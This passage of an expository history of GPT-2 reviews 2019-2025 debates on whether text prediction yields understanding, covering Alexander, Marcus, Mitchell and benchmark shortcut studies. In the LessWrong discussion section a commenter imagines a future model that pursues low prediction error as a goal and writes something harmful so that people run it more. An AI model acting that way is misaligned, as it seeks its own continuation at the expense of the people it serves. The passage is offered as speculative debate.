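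In 2019 there was little evidence on how close training could bring a model to general intelligence. GPT-2 improved with every increase in size, but its gains on LAMBADA shrank each time. Sutskever told Seabrook that researchers could not rule out reaching understanding once a network was as big as the brain. The brain has trillions of connections, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Seabrook wrote that at the rate of growth then, networks could match the brain's raw processing capacity in five years. This was a reason to expect much larger networks soon, but it didn't show what they would learn.

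### The brain as a prediction machine

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published two posts about GPT-2 within days of its release. The first, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, argued that modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world. His example was GPT-2's *Lord of the Rings* battle scene. From a prompt that mentioned only Legolas, Gimli and some orcs, GPT-2 inferred the Middle-earth setting and added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring. The heroes won and then made speeches about it, as is usual in the genre. But characters came and went for no reason, and the number of Rings changed.

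Alexander thought this read like a dream, and that the resemblance was not a coincidence. He drew on a theory in neuroscience that the brain builds a model of the world to constantly predict what it will sense next. The senses correct these predictions while a person is awake, but in a dream the predictions continue uncorrected. GPT-2 likewise continues from a prompt with no outside check.

It is less clear why uncorrected predictions should include things nobody expects, such as meeting Aragorn in a maths class. Alexander considered a theory that the brain uses sleep to simplify its model, but admitted that he didn't understand it. He also mentioned older neural networks that generate made-up data as a step in their training. Finally, he suggested that dreams and GPT-2's stories may both be the result of bad prediction. Keeping characters and settings consistent might be the hardest part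 of the task, and so the first to fail when the predictor is weak.

That last suggestion is the most plausible, and it weakens the comparison. If any poor predictor of stories would sound like a dream, the resemblance is no evidence that GPT-2 and the brain work alike. A simpler explanation for GPT-2's drift is that it treats its own output as part of the text to continue, so one mistake makes the next more likely. Alexander himself said it would be an exaggeration to claim that prediction is all the brain does.

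In his second post, which the SSC Podcast (2019) carried on 21 February, Alexander replied to a machine learning researcher who had told him that GPT-2 was still just a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet. He answered that people do this too. He imagined a series of plagiarists. The most careless copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the next swaps some words, and a better one rebuilds the whole sentence. The best keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. He argued that copying gradually becomes understanding, and that GPT-2 is partway along.

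In *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, Alexander (2019) argued that GPT-2 had picked up specific skills that nobody had taught it, such as counting to five and matching a phrase to its acronym. He thought reason might be another such skill, which GPT-2 didn't have yet but a later program could learn.

Alexander extended the idea with a thought experiment about a program like GPT-2 with nearly unlimited computing power and training text, including many mathematical proofs. He argued that if someone prompted it with "P != NP", a famous unproved statement about which problems computers can solve quickly, the program would write a valid proof by predicting one step after another. To predict that well, he reasoned, it would need a model of mathematics itself, or of the minds of mathematicians, but it would still be a pattern matcher.

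This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "pattern matching" limits what a program can do. The phrase covers everything from copying a sentence to finding a law of physics, so it doesn't settle how far GPT-2's method can go. But the thought experiment assumes unlimited resources, which is the same gap as in Sutskever's argument. Alexander showed that copying and understanding could be two ends of one scale, but not that more training would move a program along it with realistic resources.

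Nearly a year later, Alexander tried a small test of the idea, which he described in Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020). Millions of chess games are recorded as text, with "e2e4" for a pawn's move from e2 to e4. Alexander asked Branwen whether GPT-2 could learn to play from these records, and Branwen passed the idea to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had it working within a week. The program had no board and no indication that the text described a game.

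Alexander, who plays chess once every couple of years, beat the program in 26 moves. The program played the opening well and captured one of his rooks. But his amateurish moves happened to look like a standard opening, and the program gave a standard reply, moving its queen to a square from which it often attacks the king. In this game Alexander's queen stood where the king usually is, and he used it to capture the program's queen without losing anything in return.

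Presser's chess version showed that the same network could learn something very unlike an essay, as long as someone could write it down as text. It hadn't picked up chess on its own, since Presser had trained it on chess games. Alexander asked whether it meant anything that one program could write poems, compose music and play chess without being designed for those tasks, and answered, "I still don't know."

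### How much human talk is babble?

Seabrook also ran an informal test. He had GPT-2 add two sentences to a few that Pinker had written to him, then asked people where Pinker stopped. The added text cited a nonexistent "learning scientist" named Phil Zuckerman. Almost everyone guessed wrong, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director. The result could mean that GPT-2 wrote as well as Pinker or that readers don't pay much attention.

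The writer Sarah Constantin took the second view in an essay about the samples in OpenAI's announcement. They seemed completely normal when she skimmed them, and the unicorn story read like a real press release about science. When she concentrated, she found nonsense everywhere. In the fantasy battle, day turns to dusk as the morning mist clears, and in the speech by a resurrected Kennedy, scientists rebuild his brain partly from a sample taken near his chest. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She concluded that OpenAI could now pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its writing, if the judge wasn't concentrating.

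Constantin was building on an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. After eighteen years of grading, Hanson thought that most students learn which words go together and sound good, but not the ideas behind them. Most students got exam questions wrong when these associations suggested an incorrect answer. Hanson called talking from such associations "babbling" and thought it was enough for most polite conversation, and for public intellectuals discussing subjects they don't understand. Constantin had seen something similar in job interviews, where the applicants all struck her as bright but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple maths problem.

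If Constantin and Hanson are right, GPT-2 could already do much of what people do with words, but that is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Someone who believes that writing a passable school essay takes general intelligence should be very impressed by GPT-2's essay on the Civil War. Constantin and Hanson argue that it takes only a knowledge of which words go together. A passable essay would then show only that its writer has that knowledge, whether the writer is GPT-2 or a student.

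A program that understands nothing would be about as likely to write fluent prose as one that understands a lot. By Bayes' rule, reading GPT-2's prose should then barely change anyone's estimate of its intelligence, but it should change how much credit people get for writing the same kind of thing.

Alexander accepted this. He wrote that he wasn't trying to play up GPT-2 but "trying to play down humans". He and Constantin still disagreed about what people have besides babble. Constantin thought that deliberate reasoning was a separate ability, which people use only some of the time and which machine learning generally still lacked. On her view, GPT-2 had caught up with people only when they weren't concentrating. Alexander thought that reasoning was more of the same process, done better. If he was right, a better predictor would eventually reason, while on Constantin's view reasoning might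 require something new.

All the evidence for babbling here is anecdotal, and it also has a kinder explanation: people mentally correct what they read. When Seabrook first read GPT-2's continuation of a profile of Ernest Hemingway, he missed the tiny cow and the puddle of red gravy in the yard because he assumed that anyone who could write so well would know better. Readers who do this are trying to make sense of the text, and they probably supplied some of the meaning they found in GPT-2's prose.

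### Imitation as a tool

*Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a user called Gurkenglas, considered what would follow if a later version of GPT-2 could write one half of a Turing test conversation so well that the judge couldn't tell it from a person. Generating text takes far less computing power than training a model, so running a large number of simulated people would then take relatively little. Gurkenglas proposed simulating AI safety researchers and having them work out how to make advanced AI safe. The post did not address the question of understanding.

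The post suggested organizing them in a scheme called HCH, in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult copies of their own, and so on. Gurkenglas argued that this arrangement would solve the problem if human researchers could solve it at all. Gurkenglas also thought such a system would be safer than an AI that acts to achieve some goal in the world, because training only adjusts the model's parameters to predict text.

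One commenter didn't see how GPT-2 was progress toward a demanding version of the Turing test, and another doubted that it could do even simple logic. The second was at first sure that GPT-2 couldn't start sorting the list [3,1,2,2], but then realized that it might get this right for the wrong reason, because "2,3" is probably more common on the web than "3,2". The commenter proposed a harder problem, finding the median of [9,2,1,6,8], and predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least one time in five on problems like it. Someone else replied that the small public version already continued the sorting example with lists that were somewhat more sorted than not. After GPT-3 came out, a commenter added that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being specifically trained to.

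The chess game shows another weakness of imitation. GPT-2 was predicting how the game would continue, not choosing moves to win. In a comment on Slate Star Codex, Gurkenglas suggested that if Alexander blundered, the program might play badly too, as if continuing a game between two bad players. Similarly, a model trained to predict web text would imitate the people who write it, few of whom are doing original research.

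Gurkenglas argued that a prompt can get the model to write more intelligently. A model that can tell how intelligent a speaker is will predict that speaker's next words more accurately, so if the conversation so far sounds intelligent, the model should continue it intelligently. If the model isn't good enough to do this, Gurkenglas expected it to use many buzzwords and sound like someone straining to seem wise. The argument is right that prompts can improve the writing, but it leaves open by how much. Simulated researchers would be useful only if the model could predict what an expert would say about an unsolved problem, and almost no web pages contain examples of that.

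The commenters argued longest about safety. One critic imagined a very capable successor that had learned to pursue low prediction error as a goal. It might then write something harmful that caused people to run it again many times on easy predictions. Gurkenglas replied that training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, so it gives the model no reason to care whether anyone runs it again. By the end the critic thought the real danger was that training might produce a network with a goal its developers never chose. That worry applies whatever the developers train the network to do, including predicting text.

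### What prediction contributed to later systems

Sutskever's claim was about perfect prediction, and developers added other kinds of training without waiting for that. They still start by training a network to predict text, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) borrowed an image from Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who compared intelligence to a cake. Learning from unlabelled data, as GPT-2 did, is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Branwen asked whether people would soon be casually discussing a predictor a hundred times the size of GPT-3, trained on video and photos as well as text. It would be the backbone of an agent that learned to plan by reinforcement learning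 on thousands of tasks, such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes."

The note is a brief verdict on Branwen's own forecast, and it doesn't cover how much each kind of training contributes to the ability of today's systems. Their contributions are hard to separate because the later training starts from the parameters learned in pretraining. With GPT-1, OpenAI's researchers could measure what pretraining contributed by training a copy without it. That comparison would be pointless for a system that learns to write programs by reinforcement learning, because a network that starts from random parameters would almost never write a working program by chance, so there would be almost no success to reward.

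This supports a weaker claim than Sutskever's, namely that predicting text teaches a network enough about language and the world for other kinds of training to build on. It doesn't show whether prediction alone would have led to understanding, because developers added the other training first.

David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was the only person who passed Seabrook's Pinker test. In 2019 he told Seabrook that machine learning methods like GPT-2's would not achieve understanding alone, and he bet on combining them with systems built on hand-coded knowledge. Developers did later add other methods to prediction, but these were mostly more machine learning rather than hand-coded knowledge.

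## What did skeptics say GPT-2 lacked, and were they right?

Like Ferrucci, Gary Marcus doubted that learning from text would lead to understanding. He made the fullest case in January 2020, arguing that GPT-2 strung words together from surface regularities, with no model of what the text was about. This criticism combines three claims. The first, that GPT-2 failed at simple reasoning, was true. The second, that larger models of the same kind would fail too, could be tested once those models existed. The third, that a model giving the right answers would still not understand them, can't be settled by scores alone.

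### Marcus's experiment in Locke's hypothesis

In his essay for The Gradient, Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the old philosophical dispute between nativists and empiricists. Nativists, from Plato and Kant to the linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that minds start with built-in structure, such as a universal grammar or basic ideas of objects, space and time. Empiricists, following John Locke, hold that experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 suited the test because its designers gave it a network design, a learning procedure and training text, but no rules of grammar, no list of nouns and verbs, and no built-in notion that objects stay where someone left them. It also had about 8 million times as much data as the psychologist Jeffrey Elman and his colleagues had when they tried to learn language with neural networks in the 1990s.

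Marcus conceded that GPT-2's fluency was a major advance, and said that in small batches its writing often looked like a native speaker's. It usually stuck to the subject and characters in the prompt, coped with typos and missing words, and could sometimes answer a factual question, such as what to call the event in which the moon blocks the sun. It also continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. No engineer had written rules for any of this or given it a table of cities and languages.

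Then he described simple situations and let GPT-2 finish them. In its completions, two trophies on a table plus another made five, and four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, GPT-2 generated the continuation that Peter "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, its output was that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise.

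The home towns are the essay's best evidence. Marcus moved from famous cities to five smaller places, and only Figueres, in Spain, got a sensible answer. In GPT-2's completions, someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, someone from Hamburg spoke English, and people from Cleveland and Trenton spoke Spanish. If GPT-2 had learned that people tend to speak the language of the country they grew up in, Mykonos should have been as easy as Athens, provided it knew that Mykonos is in Greece. Another of Marcus's prompts avoided that problem by stating that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece. Asked for the man's most likely language, GPT-2 gave Greek on one try, Latin on another and "Coptic Arabic" on a third. It always named a language, so it had learned what kind of word comes next, but whether it named the right one seemed to depend on how often the city and its language appeared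 near each other on the web.

Yann LeCun had dismissed the trophy example because it involved numbers, which the network had not been specifically trained to handle. Marcus responded with examples of GPT-2's failures involving animals, locations, causes and medical advice. He also rejected the excuse that GPT-2 had no visual experience, arguing that people understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" without a picture.

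Marcus said much less about how often GPT-2 failed. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2019, but his essay gave no human score and didn't describe the questions. His printed examples are single random samples, so another attempt could produce a different answer. Marcus also counted this variation against GPT-2, which was reasonable because a program that had worked out what language the man from Delphi spoke wouldn't change its answer between attempts.

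Marcus attributed people's enthusiasm for GPT-2 to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see understanding in a program that only appears to converse. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, played a therapist by matching keywords, so it responded to a mention of a wife by asking about relationships. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 understood relationships no better and simply had a larger database. He noted that when *The Economist* "interviewed" GPT-2 in December 2019, the magazine dropped four weaker answers for every one it printed.

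The ELIZA effect explains readers' reactions to GPT-2 well, but the comparison gives ELIZA too much credit. A programmer wrote ELIZA's rules by hand and would have had to write more to extend it. GPT-2 learned the link between Athens and Greek from text, along with a vast number of similar links, and larger versions learned more of them. Building a larger version took only more text and computing power.

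Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed". He argued that empiricism had been given every advantage, yet the knowledge GPT-2 acquired was superficial and unreliable. He called GPT-2 accidental evidence against the blank-slate view of the mind and said it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

GPT-2 had read far more words than any child hears, yet it still lost track of how many trophies there were when a child could have counted them. That is some reason to think, as nativists do, that children start with something GPT-2 lacked. It is much weaker evidence that a machine needs the same head start, because a machine can make up for a poor start with more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. GPT-2 failed with 1.5 billion parameters, but scores were still rising with size, and nobody had yet tried 100 billion.

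### Mitchell's missing world model

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had reached a similar view two months earlier in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019). She began with a 1990s prank in which a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute wrote Stu-Bot, a program that invented titles of scientific papers from a table of which words followed which in one colleague's articles. The titles were plausible, but anything longer was nonsense. Mitchell likened the difference between Stu-Bot and GPT-2 to that between a dripping tap and Niagara Falls, but wrote that both had only learned statistical patterns in text.

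She prompted the 774-million-parameter version with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. It took several attempts to get a coherent passage, which unnerved her. The passage was articulate and seemed intentional, and it ended with links to two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. It also said that vaccines cause autism and later that they may not. On another run, the program wrote that boiling water turns it into iced water.

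OpenAI called such errors "world modeling failures". Mitchell went further, objecting that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever". She illustrated what a world model is with the sentence "Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot". A reader knows, without being told, that Susan wanted to avoid the flu, that a medical worker probably gave her the injection, that the needle hurt a little and that Susan doesn't live at the doctor's office. The reader can also imagine what happens next, such as the plaster and the sore arm, or how the visit might have gone differently.

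A system that makes errors about boiling water may still have a poor model of the world. Many people have mistaken ideas about physics, too. To tell a poor model from no model, a tester needs questions on which word association and knowledge of the situation lead to different answers.

Mitchell reported one such result on the Winograd pronoun questions, some of which can be answered by word association. GPT-2 scored about 70% on these, but only 51%, no better than guessing, on new questions that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI wrote to avoid such clues. Removing the clues makes the questions harder for any program that relies on them, but people can still answer them, and GPT-2 apparently had almost no other way to do so. Trichelair and colleagues had found that the second-largest GPT-2 scored well above chance on the original questions without an easy clue. The difference may come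 from subtler clues that remained in the original set.

### Controlled tests, mostly of other models

Prompts chosen by a critic can show that a model fails, but not how often, and rarely why. Several groups built larger tests in 2019 to find out. Most of these groups studied BERT and related models.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, examined a test in which a program gets a claim and a reason for it, and has to choose which of two unstated assumptions makes the argument work. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The argument works if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do. BERT scored a suspiciously high 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao found that certain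 words, such as "not", appeared more often in the right answer than in the wrong one. They then added a mirror image of each question, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that these words appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was no better than guessing.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, so they wrote pairs where that rule fails. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT was nearly always right where the rule worked but did far worse than chance where it failed. Its performance improved a great deal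 when the researchers added similar pairs to the training examples, which suggests that much of the problem was that the original examples included few cases where the rule failed.

Marcus cited two other studies to support his view that reasoning in such systems was "unreliable, at best". In *CLUTRR*, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues generated short stories about families and asked how two people in them were related. For example, a story might say that Kristin has a son called Justin and a mother called Carol, without stating that Carol is Justin's grandmother. They trained models on stories that needed a few steps of inference and tested them on stories that needed more. BERT did worse than a network that received the family relations as a diagram instead of as prose. Both had to do the same reasoning, so part of BERT's trouble was extracting the facts from the text in a usable form.

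In *oLMpics*, Alon Talmor and colleagues tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa on eight kinds of reasoning problem. RoBERTa could compare two people's ages, such as 21 and 35, but only when the numbers were in the usual range of human ages. A program that had learned to compare numbers would not have this limit. All the models failed the same four tasks.

None of these four studies tested GPT-2, and their results apply to it only in part. Niven and Kao, McCoy's team and Sinha's team all trained their models on examples of the task, which is how a model picks up a dataset's quirks. OpenAI had tested GPT-2 without such training, so it had no chance to learn that "not" marks the right answer. The studies' warning that a high score can come from a shortcut still applies, and GPT-2's collapse on the new pronoun questions fits the pattern.

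A writer on LessWrong described another test that did include GPT-2. It uses sets of sentences such as these:

- People need to use their air conditioner on a hot day.
- People need to use their air conditioner on a lovely day.
- People don't need to use their air conditioner on a hot day.
- People don't need to use their air conditioner on a lovely day.

A model that has learned what air conditioners are for should give the first and last sentences higher probabilities than the middle two. According to the writer, GPT-2 did worse than chance on problems of this kind because it tended to give a sentence and its opposite similar probabilities. The proposed explanation was that GPT-2 was trained only on sentences that people had thought worth writing, so its training had not taught it to avoid the others.

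The same writer nevertheless thought that GPT-2 had something like concepts. When given a sentence in which Indiana Jones ducks to avoid being decapitated and asked what the word meant, GPT-2 usually answered with some version of "cut off" or "killed" and hardly ever mentioned a head. It also named either Barack Obama or Donald Trump as the current president, depending on the prompt, because the web pages it was trained on came from both presidencies and it had no way to make its answers agree. In the writer's view, GPT-2 correctly linked recycling to the environment but was vague about whether the link was positive or negative. That would explain a sentence one reader offered as typical, in which the speaker favours recycling because it doesn't help the environment and is therefore against it.

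The writer said GPT-2 showed understanding in a teacher's sense, because it could define a word, use it, give details about it and summarize a passage. A critic in the comments replied that such tests work for students because students who can define an idea can usually reason with it too. The critic argued that GPT-2 could do the first without the second, so calling this understanding would lead people to expect reasoning that it couldn't do. Another commenter and the writer eventually agreed that they saw GPT-2's abilities in much the same way but used the word "understanding" differently.

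### The reply from grammar

One blogger who worked on AI thought the skeptics had overlooked the most important result, which was that GPT-2 wrote grammatical English. No system of its kind could do that until shortly before its release.

In 2001 Marcus published *The Algebraic Mind*, a critique of neural networks as models of human thought. Psychologists were then using networks to study small pieces of language, and Marcus reviewed 21 that modeled only the English past tense. Children who have learned the rule apply it to exceptions and say "eated", but the networks sometimes made mistakes that children don't, such as the blend "ated". Marcus argued that a network needs the right wiring to represent rules and nested structure, but that the rules don't have to be visible to someone looking inside, as long as the network follows them.

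GPT-2 handled irregular verbs, subject-verb agreement, and clauses inside clauses, all at once and in many styles. One blogger argued that either the transformer represented nested structure somewhere in its parameters, and so met the requirement Marcus had set in 2001, or fluent writing didn't require such structure. The blogger thought linguists should have found either conclusion exciting. The blogger accepted that GPT-2 had no common sense and knew nothing about the things its words refer to, but thought this made the result more interesting, because hardly anyone had expected a model to write so fluently without either.

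Some readers said GPT-2 was not very surprising, because psychologists had long regarded word choice as based on association. The blogger replied that nobody had thought association could also produce syntax. A former linguist who had studied at MIT in the 1980s admitted on a podcast that he would have said there was "no way in hell" the method would work.

A better objection concerned the word "compositionality", which usually means that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. A commenter pointed out that GPT-2 could arrange words well and still not know what they meant. Asked how many legs a dog has, it wrote that a dog has as many as a man but fewer than a gorilla. The blogger replied that any program trained only on words would lack this knowledge, whatever its design, so the lack could not be a special weakness of neural networks.

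GPT-2's grammatical prose refutes the claim that a network can't learn grammar unless grammar is built in. Marcus had conceded GPT-2's fluency, and he wrote that if a system without syntactic trees could converse and reason, it would be "a powerful indictment of linguistics". GPT-2's command of grammar doesn't show that it could reason. But that command does weaken any confident forecast about what larger networks could never learn, because the skeptics of 2001 would have said that no network could write such prose.

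### Running the prompts again

In June 2022 Alexander put Marcus's prompts to the newest version of GPT-3 and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He kept Marcus's wording exactly. He also tried a similar example each time, to check that OpenAI had not simply added the published ones by hand. The table covers the nine prompts on which GPT-2 had failed:

| Situation in the prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 version | Alexander's verdict |
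|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | Five trophies | Three trophies | Right |
| Four plates, one cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 cookies | Right |
| Keys left in a pub, owner goes home | On a genie in a tower in England | In the owner's purse | Wrong |
| Water bottle breaks and all the water comes out | A few drops of beer remain | A third of a litre of water remains | Wrong |
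| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | You get sick of it fast | You will probably die | Right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | The foot cramps | The foot bleeds | Unsure |
| Growing up in Mykonos | Fluent Creole | Fluent Greek | Right |
| Growing up in Trenton | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish | Unsure |
| Growing up in Hamburg | Fluent English | Fluent German | Right |

That makes five to seven out of nine, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander also reran six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of six. One prompt asked how to get a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow. GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half in 2020 and removing the table's legs in 2022.

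Alexander thought that some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the questions, because the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the answer to a puzzle. People who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, don't normally tell other Americans that they speak fluent English, so a speaker who mentions being fluent in a language may well mean Spanish. When Alexander asked instead about a person's first language, the model answered English. When he asked directly where the keys were, it placed them on the table in the bar. This defence covers at most a few of GPT-2's errors, and it doesn't cover the model's total of five for two trophies plus one more, which no ordinary writer would give.

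Marcus answered the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, arguing that it mattered whether the general kind of failure persisted, and that results on particular strings of words showed little. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had added his examples. It had also never given him and his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, an account to test the original GPT-3, so a stranger on Twitter had run about 150 examples for them. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change", because they still lacked a model of the world.

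Davis pointed out that Alexander had tested only the prompts the older model got wrong, so he could find improvements but not prompts on which the newer model did worse. This selection can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a model gets each question right half the time by luck, and someone reruns only the questions it failed, it will get about half of them right the second time.

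Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, gave the full results of their 2020 tests, which had 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers out of 157, a success rate of 45%. If the model had not improved at all and every prompt had a 45% chance of success, a rerun of six failures would produce at least four successes about a quarter of the time. So Alexander's 4.5 out of 6 is weak evidence that the 2022 version improved on the original GPT-3. When Davis reran the whole set, he did find a more modest change, with fewer wild answers, some new successes and some answers that got worse.

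The evidence that the 2022 model improved on GPT-2 is stronger. GPT-2 scored 20.6% on Marcus's benchmark, and a model with that accuracy would get five or more of the nine prompts right only about 2% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide because the benchmark questions were different from the nine prompts, but Marcus didn't dispute the improvement.

Later models solved the remaining problems, and today's models routinely answer questions like these. In 2023 a LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. One commenter worried that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on these famous examples, and another reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. In the summer of 2025 a reader of Astral Codex Ten tried the Springfield prompt on a model of that time, which concluded that Peter loves Susan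 and wrote out the rule of logic that makes the inference valid.

In July 2025, Alexander wrote in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) that he had won a three-year bet with a reader that image generators would learn to draw scenes with several objects in specified relations, such as a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth. In a passage preserved on the *GPT-2* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he contrasted GPT-2's failure to add two and one with a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao, who had compared working with a newer AI to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. Models have improved a good deal since Tao's remark, so his comparison is now out of date.

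Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered the skill the bet was about. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he reported that the same image generator failed four times in a row to draw a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures in a line. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that training on the published prompts couldn't explain the generator's success, because it also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty.

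Both men had a point, because they were measuring different things. Alexander asked whether problems of a given difficulty stay unsolved, and they didn't, while Marcus asked whether a determined critic could still find problems that a model fails, and in 2025 one could. Marcus's standard is very hard for a model to meet. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* page, Alexander himself once gave a 30% chance that Marcus would still be able to find at least three fairly ordinary situations in which the best language models usually made ridiculous errors that a teenager would avoid.

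### Did size fix the failures?

The skeptics' forecast was about larger models of the same kind, but the models that solved Marcus's prompts differed from GPT-2 in more than size. In 2022, a reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the newest GPT-3, which Alexander had described as bigger, might have differed from the original GPT-3 mainly because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions. A model trained that way is more likely to treat a half-finished story about trophies as a question that has an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training the model to give answers it could already work out.

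The original GPT-3 is a cleaner test, because it was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and was trained in basically the same way. Alexander wrote that it solved many of the problems Marcus had found in GPT-2. But it failed on nearly half of the prompts that Davis and Marcus designed to be difficult for it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander argued that failures at a small size proved little. GPT-2 had around 1 billion parameters, GPT-3 had around 100 billion, and the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, by a guess he called irresponsible. By his guess, a system 100,000 times smaller than the brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. Alexander saw no reason to conclude from this that a brain-sized version would fail, though he was only close to 50% confident that scaling would work.

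In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that he had never claimed to have proof. He argued that researchers had given large models a very good try, with huge budgets, and that the models' failures were evidence for looking elsewhere. He listed Mitchell, Judea Pearl and LeCun among others who thought scale would not be enough. Marcus put the chance that human-level AI would need a new paradigm at 90%, and the chance that it would need to include symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and stored propositions, at 80%. Alexander's forecasts implied 60% and 34%.

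These forecasts about the path to human-level AI are hard to judge. Marcus promised to admit his error publicly if a "GPT-10" that was simply a larger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Developers never increased size alone, because adding other kinds of training worked. Marcus also wrote that he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system that could store and retrieve symbolic statements in memory. Many current systems keep notes in files and write programs to check their own work. He could call that a partial vindication, though Alexander could reply that the part that does the reasoning is still a large network trained first to predict text.

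Many people took a weaker forecast from Marcus's essay, which is easier to judge and turned out to be wrong. They expected networks that start with no knowledge of objects, places or logic to keep failing simple questions about them. Later models could count the trophies without anyone building in a grammar, a map or a theory of physical objects. Marcus was right to suspect that developers would need more than next-word prediction, but, as with Ferrucci's bet, what they added was mostly more learning.

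### Does a right answer show understanding?

Alexander granted that passing Marcus's tests doesn't prove understanding. He imagined a new version of ELIZA that no longer said hello in the middle of a conversation. Fixing that embarrassing fault would not make it anything like a mind. So a skeptic can accept every later success and still hold that the models only match patterns on a larger scale.

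This position is consistent, but someone who thinks right answers would have shown nothing can't treat the wrong answers of 2020 as revealing. If GPT-2's wrong answers made it less likely that the program had a model of the world, then right answers from a later model make it more likely that the later one does, unless it has seen the answers before. Marcus took an intermediate view. He argued that many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a psychologist can learn very little from one correct answer, and that a model which succeeds on published prompts but does poorly on new ones probably lacks a robust mechanism. By that reasoning, broad success on new questions should be substantial evidence that a model has one.

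Alexander also questioned whether people have the distinct faculty that critics found missing. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, figures that match 11 and 9.5 out of the 15 prompts he had rerun. He argued that the child has every part of the brain that adults have and just does the same things less well. He also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had only seen black bears and didn't talk about what he had not seen. Alexander took this to mean that abstract logic is a skill people build, with effort and schooling, on top of something more like pattern matching.

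Marcus answered that human-level AI shouldn't have to reproduce human weaknesses. People are bad at arithmetic, and nobody would praise a computer for making the same mistakes. This is a fair point about what engineers should aim for, but Alexander was arguing about what wrong answers reveal. If a five-year-old can fail over a quarter of the questions and still have a model of the world, then failing them can't show that a program has none. At most, such failures, like Mitchell's example of boiling water, show that the program's model is patchy.

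Scores could support a stronger conclusion if they came with evidence about how a network arrives at its answers, but almost no such evidence existed for GPT-2 in 2019. Mitchell described its more than one billion parameters as a mystery even to the people who built it, so her statement that it had no world models at all went beyond what anyone could observe.

Mitchell made one bet that outside observers can judge. She noted that speech recognition had turned out to need only statistics, not understanding. But she wrote that she would bet against a computer learning to converse like the one in *Star Trek* through more layers and better data alone, without understanding. People now hold long conversations with language models every day. Developers used more than layers and data to get there, so she did not lose the bet outright. But anyone who still denies that these models understand has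 to accept that conversation requires much less understanding than Mitchell supposed.

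## How did the staged release affect what people concluded?

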